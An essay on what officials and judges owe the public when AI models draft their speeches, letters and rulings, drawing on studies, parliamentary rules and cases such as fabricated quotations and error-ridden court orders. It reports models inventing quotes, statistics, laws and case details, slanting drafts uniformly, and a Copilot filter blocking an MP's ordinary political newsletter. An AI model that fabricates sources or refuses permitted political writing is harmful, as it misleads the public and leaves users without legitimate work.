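Drafts written by models sometimes contain invented facts and quotations, and a guess in them may be worded as confidently as a fact. People make things up too, but a speechwriter who invents a statistic normally knows it, and one who is unsure can write "check this" in the margin.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that models cannot assess the quality of the information they use. That is now too sweeping, because many models can look things up and compare a draft with its sources. Small error rates still add up. If a speech contains 20 factual claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one speech in five would contain a mistake. An equally reliable speechwriter would make mistakes just as often, but she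 could tell the minister which claims she was least sure of and where she had found them.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines cannot be held responsible for their outputs, this also affects when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief. A minister can take an aide's word that a bill has 40 clauses partly because the aide will have to answer for a mistake. Nobody has vouched for the number in a model's draft, so the minister needs to see the bill or ask someone who has read it.

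A thermometer, like a model, cannot vouch for anything, yet people trust thermometers because they have a good record on one narrow task. People could come to trust a model for the same reason, but few offices have measured how often their model is wrong about their own legislation. Until they do, an official who could reasonably have relied on a good speechwriter's checks has to arrange her own.

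### One drafter for rival parties

A speechwriter who secretly worked for both the government and the opposition would have a serious conflict of interest. The same AI model can draft speeches for both every day. It has no loyalty to either side, but it may slant both sides' drafts in the same way.

Suppose researchers could measure the slant in each speech that the official did not choose, on a scale where 0 means none. A hundred speechwriters have independent slants centred on 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of 5 points. Some lean one way and some the other, so their slants mostly cancel out. The average across all 100 typically differs from 0 by about:

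5/√100 = 0.5 points

Now suppose all 100 offices use the same model, which has a slant of 2 points. Every draft leans the same way, so the average slant stays at 2 points however many offices there are.

Each official is better off with the model, because its unchosen slant is 2 points rather than a speechwriter's typical 5, but the legislature is worse off because its average slant rises from about 0.5 to 2. The model's shared slant exceeds the speechwriters' average once there are more than about six offices, since 5/√n falls below 2 when n is greater than 6.25. Officials might therefore all be satisfied with their own drafts even as the overall debate shifted.

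The calculation flatters speechwriters by assuming that their slants are independent. Many of them went to the same universities and read the same newspapers. If the correlation between any two speechwriters' slants were 0.15, the typical average slant would be:

5 × √(0.15 + 0.85/100) ≈ 2.0 points

A modest shared background among speechwriters could therefore slant speeches as much as the model does. But the speechwriters' slant would probably change slowly as people came and went, whereas a developer can change a model's slant for every office overnight.

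Using several models helps only if their slants differ, and four of the six models in the Swedish study had similar profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* gives a possible example from trade policy. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots' agreement suggests that models from different companies can give the same answer to a policy question. The match with the tariffs does not prove that an official used a chatbot, since a person could have thought of the formula too.

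Officials could edit out some of the slant, but they would have to remove three-quarters of it to get from 2 points back to 0.5. They also can't detect a shared slant by reading only their own drafts. The duty to look for one therefore belongs mainly to the people who buy the tools for a government or legislature, because they can compare several models.

### Who asserts a model-drafted sentence?

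Philosophers disagree about whether a model can assert anything, that is, put a claim forward as true and be answerable for it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They think models trained to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second. But a model can produce a "proxy assertion" on a person's behalf.

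Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), point out that a proxy assertion normally has a clear principal, the person on whose behalf it is made. When Siri reads out a text message from your brother, your brother is the one telling you something. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no such principal. A minister's model-drafted speech fits the proxy account much better, because she delivers it as her own.

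According to Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If a chatbot promises to repay a family, that family has a claim against someone, and Löhr objects that treating the chatbot as its owner's proxy does not settle who that is. This is a problem for a ministry whose chatbot answers the public directly, but much less of one when the minister makes the promise herself, because the family can hold her to it whether or not she wrote or even read the sentence.

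An organisation can also endorse a machine's outputs in advance. Williams and Bayne discuss a department that implicitly endorses its automated traffic fines. This is manageable because the fines are similar and the department knows the rules for issuing them. A legislator who agreed in advance to endorse whatever a model wrote about any bill would be committed to positions nobody had yet thought of.

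### Blame without credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that carelessness is enough for someone to deserve blame, but that credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A minister who barely reads a model's draft would therefore deserve little praise if it was excellent, but could deserve full blame if it misled people. By that standard, Ron Paul's spokesman was admitting carelessness rather than excusing it when he spoke of "not paying closer attention".

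Several of the same researchers tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Some participants read that Robin had written the post unaided, and others read that a standard model had written it. They then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used the model.

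| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. In the other three countries, Robin received less credit when using a model, but not clearly less blame. In every version, Robin was a blogger who only skimmed the post, so the results may not apply to an official who reads a draft carefully.

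Other participants read that Robin had used a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. In China this made no clear difference to Robin's credit. In Britain and the United States it restored most of the credit. Robin still scored about 4 points lower in Britain and 7 points lower in the United States than in the unaided version, but these gaps could be due to chance. A minister's office might get the same benefit by training a model on her old speeches, even if nobody thought any harder about the new one.

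As Earp and colleagues note, getting less credit and just as much blame gives people a reason not to admit using AI. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) found that people often don't disclose it even when little is at stake. Thirty people produced holiday postcards by methods ranging from writing alone to taking a finished text from GPT-3. They tended to say that the AI-written texts should belong to the AI. But for each way of using the AI, only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author when they posted the cards on a website.

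In a second study, 96 people heard that one card came from an AI and another from a ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. When they then chose authors from a list, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test result of 31.92 cannot be right for a gap of eight people. They name McNemar's test, which divides the square of the gap by the number of people who credited only one of the two. That number must be at least eight, so the result can be at most 64/8, or 8.

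The second study is therefore weak evidence that people treat AI ghostwriters worse than human ones. An office can learn more from the rise in the share of people who credited the AI, from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Putting "AI" on the list probably contributed to that rise, though the studies also differed in other ways. A form with a field for who or what drafted a speech may work better than a general instruction to be open about it.

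### Seven candidate duties

These differences suggest seven duties for an official who delivers a model's draft.

| Duty | What it requires | What changes when a model drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The official, or a named person acting for her, reads the final version in full | A request for one edit can change other paragraphs |
| Verify | Someone checks facts and quotations against the originals | No drafter has vouched for them |
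| Endorse | The official decides that she holds the position, and holds it that strongly | The draft may contain a position that nobody in the office chose |
| Explain | The official can defend the main points without the tool | She may never have discussed them with anyone |
| Correct | The official puts errors right in her own name | Very little |
| Keep records | The office keeps the prompts, the drafts and the approver's name | No speechwriter will remember what happened |
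| Disclose | The office tells the audience that a model drafted the text | Audiences may expect a speechwriter but not a model |

The duties to read, verify, endorse, explain and correct also apply to a speechwriter's draft, although officials have often neglected them. In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt complained to an aide that he could not deliver a speech he had neither worked on nor read, but then delivered its first page. An official can leave less of this work to a model than to a speechwriter.

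Record-keeping is closer to a new duty. Fifty years later, Sorensen could explain how he and Kennedy had divided the work on Kennedy's book *Profiles in Courage*, but no one can interview a model decades from now about a speech from 2026. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that anyone submitting a journal article include their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix, as they did themselves. An official's office could keep the same material without publishing it.

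A duty to disclose is the hardest duty to derive from the comparison with speechwriters. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would have authors acknowledge a model as they would a human contributor, for substantial help but not for a little rewording. In politics, the same principle would weigh against disclosure, because politicians rarely acknowledge their speechwriters. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the view that thanking the speechwriter at the end would make most speeches less effective. A duty to disclose therefore needs a separate argument, such as that the audience would otherwise be misled.

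### Hard cases

A ceremonial greeting does not need all seven duties in full. If a member congratulates a rowing club on its fiftieth anniversary, someone should read the message and check the club's name and age, and the office should apologise if either is wrong. But there is no argument to explain, and the member can reasonably let an aide approve such messages. A saved copy is a sufficient record, and few recipients would expect a disclosure. A letter of condolence is different, because its value depends on the member having thought about the family. A participant in Draxler and colleagues' study worried that people "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

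An official may be unable to read the final version of a translated text. Suppose a minister in New Brunswick, which is officially bilingual, writes in English that the government "will eventually repay" some families. A careless French version might use *éventuellement*, which means "possibly". The minister endorsed the English text and can explain it, but someone fluent in French has to check the translation. The office should keep the original, correct both versions if they differ, and label an unchecked machine translation so that readers know to consult the English. Most of this would also apply to a human translator's work.

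An official who speaks in a second language may write her own speech and ask a model to make it sound natural. She has already decided what to say, so the main risk is that the model changes how strongly she says it. The British experiment described earlier found that models made writers seem more confident and more extreme, so she should keep her original and check words such as "must" and "never" against it. She should be able to meet the duty to explain in her first language, because it should test whether she understands her argument, not how fluent she is. Requiring her to disclose routine language help would single her out for using help that her colleagues don't need.

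A member with no staff has the strongest claim to use a model but the least time to check its drafts. Knapp and Hulbert describe a similar problem in American courts, where lawyers sometimes ghostwrite documents for people who cannot afford full representation. Courts read an unrepresented person's documents more leniently, so some judges object that hidden help gives that person an unfair advantage. But an appeals court cleared a New York lawyer who had meant to help her clients and "not to deceive the court". The objection has less force in a legislature, where a member without staff gets no special leniency and may face a minister with a team of speechwriters.

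A lack of staff doesn't excuse false claims, because the public relies on them just as much. If each fact takes three minutes to check, a speech with 20 facts takes an hour. A member who has only fifteen minutes can keep the five that matter most and cut the rest. Keeping records takes almost no work, because the chat history may already contain the prompts and drafts. The duty to explain is the most demanding, because no aide can help when a reporter calls, but a shorter speech leaves less to explain.

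## What do politicians and ministers owe the public for model-drafted words?

Politicians' duties about what they say in public predate language models and apply no matter who or what drafted the words. Politicians must not mislead the legislature and must correct the record when they get something wrong, and ministers must answer questions in person.

### Duties that already apply

Under Britain's Ministerial Code, ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information and correct any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. The prime minister expects those who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation. A minister who reads out a statistic she believes is true, but which a model invented, has not knowingly misled anyone, and her main duty is to correct it. If she leaves the figure on the record after being told it is false, she does so deliberately.

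Trusting other people's information is not always a defence. In 2023 the House of Commons Privileges Committee found that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled the House about gatherings in Downing Street during the pandemic. It rejected his defence that he had relied on his advisers' assurances, partly because he had attended some of the gatherings and partly because the assurances came from communications staff. A minister who repeats a model's figure may know nothing that contradicts it, but she can't point to anyone who vouched for it.

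British ministers correct errors through the official transcript. In Hansard (2025), the page with Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper's 28 October answers on Sudan has a footnote pointing to a correction published two weeks later. People who only watched a clip of the debate won't see the footnote.

Members can also correct a false claim by raising a point of order, an appeal to the chair. The Labour MP Justin Madders did this after someone claimed he had spoken and voted for digital ID in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. He had been speaking in the main chamber at the time, and he traced the claim to Google's AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). Madders could disprove the claim because the official record showed where he had been. An invented fact in the record itself would be harder to correct, since people use the record to check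 other claims.

### Why the courts stay out

Courts can do little about what politicians say in a legislature. In Britain, Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 stops courts from questioning speeches in Parliament, and the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution gives members of Congress similar protection. This legislative immunity prevents governments and rich litigants from using the courts to silence members. It also means that people cannot sue over false accusations that members make against them in the chamber.

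The legislature can still discipline its members by demanding an apology, suspending them or, in some cases, expelling them. But their colleagues must agree to it, and a governing majority may not want to punish one of its own. A prime minister can dismiss a minister but may be reluctant for similar reasons. Most enforcement therefore falls to opponents who ask awkward questions, journalists who check the facts, and voters.

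Immunity depends on where the politician uses the words. Suppose a model invents a fraud conviction for a businessman, and an MP's office puts the sentence in both her speech to Parliament and her press release. He can't sue over the speech but may be able to sue over the press release. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in 1979, when it held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause did not protect Senator William Proxmire's newsletters and press releases mocking a scientist's research. An office that uses one chat to produce the speech, the press release and the social media posts can easily repeat a false sentence where immunity doesn't apply.

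### Two officials who revealed the model's part

On 20 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Conservative MP Luke Evans told the Commons he was going to quote something and that "this may be a first". The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022) puts the speech that followed in quotation marks. Labour's Kevin Brennan intervened to ask whether Evans had written it himself, and Evans replied that ChatGPT had, according to ITV News' *Tory MP Luke Evans reads out AI-generated speech in House of Commons* (2022).

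Evans had asked for "a Churchillian speech" on the state of the country over the past 12 months. The full text, in Bosworth Conservatives' *Dr Luke Evans MP gives first AI-generated speech in the Commons*, praises the government's record on the economy and Brexit, although he had not asked for praise. The speech ends with "Success is not final, failure is not fatal", which the model attributed to Winston Churchill. Churchill scholars have found no evidence that he said it.

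The first model-drafted speech in the Commons therefore contained a false quotation. Evans was only its animator, because he presented the whole text as someone else's words and used it to argue for a regulator of algorithms. If he had delivered it as his own, he would have owed the House a correction. Penny Mordaunt, who closed the debate for the government, praised the speech as "a parliamentary first".

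Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, did something similar in May 2023, in her traditional speech to parliament before its summer break. Partway through, she said, "What I have just read here is not from me", and added that no other human had written it either. RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI* lists some of ChatGPT's lines, including "I am proud of what we have achieved together". Frederiksen told members that the model had got some details of the government's programme wrong, and called its abilities "both fascinating and terrifying".

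Frederiksen briefly let her audience think the words were her own, whereas Evans said from the start that he was quoting. Both named the model while their audiences were still in the room. Their speeches are poor guides to ordinary practice because the point was to reveal the model, and an official who uses one to save time has no such reason to mention it.

### Two whose offices got caught

In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the amendment's summary included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An aide had pasted in part of a chat. The words before the time stamp were probably the end of the aide's prompt,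 since Claude's reply would have come after the time stamp.

Luna freely admitted it. "Most staff use it," she wrote, and she later said there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary". She was right, and the aide had broken no House rules. But nobody seems to have read the summary closely before filing it, even though members had hundreds of amendments to consider and many would have relied on summaries to decide which to read.

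The error in a speech by Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was much harder to see. On 27 June 2025, at the Almedalen political festival, she quoted a series of Swedish feminists on men. One was the journalist Elina Pahnke, whom Busch quoted as saying that men's power "is concrete, and it crushes lives". Nearly seven weeks later, Pahnke wrote in the newspaper Aftonbladet that she could not remember writing this or find any evidence that she had.

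Busch apologised that evening and confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotation, according to The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025). She called it something Pahnke "did not say verbatim". That understates the problem, because there was no sign that Pahnke had said it in any form. The closest match Pahnke found was a headline on a colleague's article.

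When Busch's staff asked the tool for its source, it cited a deleted tweet, with like and retweet counts, and a 2017 magazine article. It is unclear whether they asked before or after the speech. A deleted tweet is hard to check, but someone could have looked up the article. Pahnke herself called the invented line "by no means a stupid quote". Minerva Suvanto, who led the study of undisclosed AI use in parliamentary texts, told Chalmers University of Technology that such texts are often so persuasive that their own writers may miss the errors.

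Busch promised that her team would work differently, and opposition politicians criticised the government's use of AI. She gave the speech outside parliament, so legislative immunity probably would not have covered it. But an apology was a more useful remedy than a lawsuit over a plausible sentence.

Luna's summary was obviously wrong and apparently did little harm, and people spotted it quickly. Busch's quotation misrepresented a named person and stood for weeks, until that person happened to notice it. If Busch had attributed the line to someone who had died, it might still be in circulation. Relying on the press and the public to detect mistakes therefore works better for minor ones than for serious ones.

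### Rules and their force

The clearest advice on labelling comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments. Its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) advises parliaments that use generative AI to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". The IPU offers its ethical principles as a model that parliaments can adopt "if they wish", so the advice is not binding.

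The IPU addressed that part of the guidelines to senior managers and IT professionals, and it is doubtful whether an MP's speech counts as one of a parliament's documents. In a short version of its *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* written for MPs, the IPU asks more vaguely for clear communication about when and how AI is in use. It also suggests, in a checklist, that parliaments write their own rules on disclosing AI use in legislative work. A committee of the IPU (2026) took up AI again in April, but it too could only call on parliaments to act.

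British rules are also mostly advice. The UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* is "a source of advice" for members and staff who want to use AI safely, rather than a code that the Commons can punish them for breaking. According to w4mp's *You are a casework officer in an MP’s office”…* (2025), everyone with a parliamentary account can use a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

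The civil servants who draft for ministers have separate guidance. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in March 2026 that it covers the safe and responsible use of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late May, an MP asked how the government ensured transparency when AI helps to draft advice to ministers. The reply of 8 June (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026) cites an ethics framework of guidance and a self-assessment, which leaves teams to judge their own work. The Ministerial Code carries more weight because a minister can lose her job over it, but it requires only that her statements be accurate, not that she tell the public who drafted them.

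The US House has firmer rules on paper. Its current guidance, which The Washington Post obtained, bars staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, making deepfakes, and using AI for personnel decisions or to finalise legislation, though AI may help to write a bill. Staff who break the rules could in theory lose their access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines or prison. The Senate has its own policy, but nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking its AI rules. Most staff said they didn't know what the rules were.

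Individual offices can go further. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Staff must take training, and her office makes unannounced checks. Her policy may be the most enforceable of the American rules, because she employs the people it covers and can inspect their work. But it depends entirely on her, and nobody inside the office can discipline her if she ignores it.

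Italy's Chamber of Deputies has considered a broader rule, under which members would disclose AI use that had a significant impact on material meant for people outside the Chamber, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. Whoever decides to use the AI would remain responsible for the content. A committee received the draft guidelines on 30 July 2026 and planned to adopt them in September. If adopted, the guidelines would set general criteria and rules of conduct, separate from the labelling duties in EU law.

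None of these rules clearly penalizes a member for failing to tell the chamber that a model drafted a speech. Parliaments have some reason to be cautious about introducing such a penalty. The Italian draft says AI use must not compromise members' freedom to carry out their mandate, and a presiding officer who could punish undisclosed drafting could use that power against the opposition. A parliament could avoid most of that risk by requiring offices to keep their prompts and drafts, while leaving members free to say what they like.

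### Asking for the chat logs

Such records already exist for some officials, and the public can sometimes get them through freedom of information laws, which let people request records that public bodies hold. According to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, these records include the text that staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they used. If the tool saves past conversations, the public body has to search them.

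Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT. In January 2025 somebody asked his department, DSIT, for his entire chat history. Officials refused on grounds of cost in DSIT's *Response* (2025) of 11 February. They estimated that separating his official chats from his personal ones, which the law did not cover, would exceed the limit of £600, or 24 hours' work. They suggested a narrower request that they could answer, for a plain text copy of his official prompts and the replies.

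Somebody submitted that request the same day. DSIT's *Response* (2025) of 11 March contains seven questions from Kyle. He asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply. He did not ask for a speech or a statement. The question about small businesses came closest to policy, and the model gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support. We cannot tell from the log whether Kyle believed any of them.

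DSIT confirmed in its *Response* (2025) of 10 April that it held AI prompts and answers from four other ministers, but it withheld them. It also refused a request for the chatbot records of UK ministers in general, according to its *FOI2025-00262* (2025). Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), summarising a New Scientist report, notes that departments had no record of the prompts that civil servants typed into Redbox, the government's own chatbot. The public therefore can't obtain those prompts by requesting records.

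Britain's freedom of information law also does not cover individual MPs, and the American federal one does not cover Congress, so a journalist could not have used either to get the chats of Evans or Luna's aide. AI also puts pressure on the people who answer requests. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) describes a growing number of requests that the public has written with AI, some of which misquote the law.

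### What the logs showed in Washington State

The most detailed evidence of how officials use AI models comes from local government. Reporters from two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Their coverage is mostly about Bellingham and Everett, which replied fastest and most fully.

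Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, compared the cities' ChatGPT logs with the texts they sent out. An assistant to Bellingham mayor Kim Lund asked ChatGPT for a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the model's output in whole or in part. Everett mayor Cassie Franklin sent a letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt.

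Lund said she reads such drafts "top to bottom" and feels that the words are hers. If so, she is their principal in the full sense, even though a model wrote many of them. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote the drone letter, but said she was comfortable with them using AI. She also said that people "would want to know" when government uses it, but the letter included no disclosure.

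Everett's mid-2024 guidance told staff to label AI-generated material they released to outside audiences for policy decisions. Under state guidelines from 2023, a label should also name the model, give the exact prompt and identify the person who reviewed the output (Sanford, 2025, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*). None of the records Sanford reviewed for the first article carried a disclosure.

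An Everett employee also used ChatGPT for a $7 million housing grant application, including more than 20 letters of support for other organisations and elected leaders to sign. The final application contained 23 letters, nearly all identical to the model's versions. Applicants have long drafted letters for their supporters, and the people who signed may have agreed with every word. But a reader at the federal housing department could easily have mistaken the letters for independently written endorsements.

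The logs also contain some reassuring evidence that staff checked ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT invented airport passenger figures for Bellingham and cited a non-existent state law for Everett, but staff corrected most of its errors before publication. When it said 29 public comments expressed concern about rapid development, an employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing.

A ChatGPT log revealed a purpose that the final document did not show. A Bellingham employee preparing a contract for billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne, and then asked it to exclude a rival "without explicitly saying so". KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the resulting requirement appeared word for word in the final document. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with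 a bid about $1 million higher than the rival's.

The requirement looked like neutral technical language. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. This one came to light through the chat log. The city opened an independent investigation after the reporters contacted it, and Lund said an initial assessment suggested there was more context to consider. Neither the log nor the contract shows how much the wording affected the selection committee's choice.

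Exposure like this may encourage officials to leave no record. The requests returned no chats from elected officials in either city, although Lund said she had used ChatGPT and Claude. She had not logged in, so the chats were not saved. She considered the work "transitory", and so outside the state's record-keeping law, but said she now makes sure she is logged in. Requiring officials to use an account that saves their chats would help more than reminding them to label documents, because nobody would have to judge which chats matter. According to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, the stories have prompted similar investigations elsewhere in the United States.

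### More capacity, or an absurd debate?

The best argument for model drafting is that many politicians have too much work and too few staff. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, uses AI for speeches, research, constituents' emails and legislation. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, the Labour MP Mike Reader says he receives more than 500 emails a week. He defends using AI as long as "a human always has the final say" on what leaves the office.

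How much time this saves depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose each of Reader's 500 weekly emails needs its own reply, which takes eight minutes to write or two minutes to check. Writing them all would take about 67 hours a week, and checking a model's drafts would take about 17. The saving would disappear if checking took as long as writing. Charlotte Nichols, another Labour MP, suspects it might, saying that having staff check everything by hand "sounds like more work, not less" and that MPs need twice as many staff.

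A constituent may also want someone to think seriously about their complaint, which a quick check of a drafted reply can't supply. When Bre Garcia complained to the city of Bellingham about an unploughed street, an employee asked ChatGPT for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but told her that crews had been out, then added four words to it. The reply did contain the city's position, because the employee had supplied the main point. But after learning how the city had written it, Garcia wondered "if anybody actually sat down to seriously think about what I was saying".

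Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative MP who called the Commons absurd, objects to MPs relying on the whips, who manage party discipline, as well as on AI. In September 2025 he complained that Labour members were delivering "ChatGPT generated press releases", The Independent reported. The next day he criticised members who rely on ChatGPT or on questions from the whips, asking "Who are you representing?" in a post quoted in Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* (2025).

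Whips were handing out questions long before ChatGPT, so a ban on models would not satisfy Tugendhat. A model could even make a backbencher more independent by helping her write a speech her party would never have drafted for her, but only if she brings her own argument. If she pastes in the party's handout and asks for a five-minute speech, the model makes it easier for her to say what the whips wanted.

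Suspicion can also hurt MPs who write their own speeches. Reader and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for stock phrases in other MPs' speeches. A member who wrote every word herself but begins with "I rise to speak" can lose their attention as quickly as one who used a model. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP who does not use AI, thinks members should write speeches from scratch if they want to develop their own style.

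The tools help some politicians more than others. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. At Westminster, a similar filter stopped an MP from using Copilot to write a newsletter, according to *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026). A minister can use such a tool to announce a policy, but an opposition member may be unable to use it to attack one. She may then turn to a personal chatbot account, where her parliament has less control over the data.

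Helping each member do more can also overload everyone else. Davies, a senior Commons official, reports that MPs have recently sometimes submitted 500 or more written questions a day, compared with a historical average of about 300. She does not say how many of them AI drafted, though other Commons clerks have blamed AI for the growth. Her colleagues tested an AI tool for editing the questions but made little progress with it. As an emergency measure, they cut the number of rules they apply to questions.

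## What do judges owe the parties when a model drafts a ruling?

A judge's reasons matter more than a minister's speech, because a ruling can take away someone's money, home or liberty. Voters can still judge a minister by how she voted, even if she gave a poor speech for a good bill. A judge must reach her ruling personally, after considering what both sides said. The parties can't watch her do this, so the written reasons are their main evidence that she did. The losing side also needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal.

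A judge who signs a ruling is answerable for it whether or not she read it first, as a politician is for a speech. But the parties are also entitled to a decision that the judge made herself. The law accepts first drafts by law clerks because the judge is supposed to decide the case and supervise the clerk.

### What good reasons prove

When a model drafts a ruling, thorough reasons are weaker evidence that the judge considered the arguments carefully. Suppose judges who write their own rulings consider the arguments carefully in 90 of every 100 cases. They write thorough reasons in 90% of those cases, but in only 10% of the cases they neglect, because it is hard to explain a decision you haven't thought about. Of the 82 rulings with thorough reasons, 81 follow careful consideration, so a party who receives thorough reasons can be almost 99% sure that the judge was careful.

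Now suppose that a model lets careless judges produce thorough reasons 90% of the time too. Careful judges still produce 81 thorough rulings, but careless judges now produce nine. A party who receives a thorough ruling can be only 90% sure (81/90) that her judge was careful, which is what she would have assumed before reading it. The figures are invented, but thorough reasons do stop being evidence of a judge's care once careless judges can produce them as often as careful ones.

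Bad reasons are still revealing, and most of the known cases came to light because of obvious mistakes.

### Wingate and Neals

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. After the state's lawyers raised the problem, Wingate replaced the order, removed the original from the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical".

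Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked for an explanation that October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the docket. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. That is a broad use of the word, because a judge has to know who the parties are and what the statute says before any legal reasoning can begin.

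Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June refusing to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer wrote to him on 22 July about the opinion's false quotations and misstated case outcomes. The letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. An unnamed person told reporters that a "temporary assistant" had used AI, and Neals (2025) later confirmed to the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. This broke his chambers' policy, which he had given staff only orally.

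Neals's corrected opinion in late August again refused to dismiss the case. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". He did not mention ChatGPT there, so someone who read only the opinion would not learn why the draft was wrong.

Both judges said that an early draft had skipped the usual review, but neither explained who had put it on the docket or whether he had read it first. The parties most needed to know those two things. If a judge never read the draft, his court issued an order that no judge had made, whereas a judge who read it and missed the errors was careless.

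The two letters, written a day apart by judges in different states, also share wording. Both include the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and other passages match almost word for word. A common template or adviser is a likely explanation, since both judges sent their letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which forwarded them to Grassley. Nothing suggests that a model was involved, but the shared wording is awkward in letters about judges taking responsibility for their words.

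Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it, and staff must attach a printout of each case cited. Printouts are a good defence against invented cases, but they would have done little about the wrong parties and the four people unconnected to the case. Only a comparison with the case file would catch those errors. His letter also gives the lawsuit's number as 25-cv-417 in one place and 21-cv-417 in two others, a small error that a second reader should catch.

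Neals has put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. The intern had already broken the ban when it was oral, so drafts still need to be reviewed. Grassley accepted that the role of junior staff helps explain the errors but argued that "it ultimately doesn't matter", since a lawyer could not use that excuse either (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*).

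### A conviction annulled and restored

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. The defence appealed, largely over security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant. The appeal judges noticed that the judgment contained the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" just above the section that rejected the defence's objections to this evidence. The defence had not raised this.

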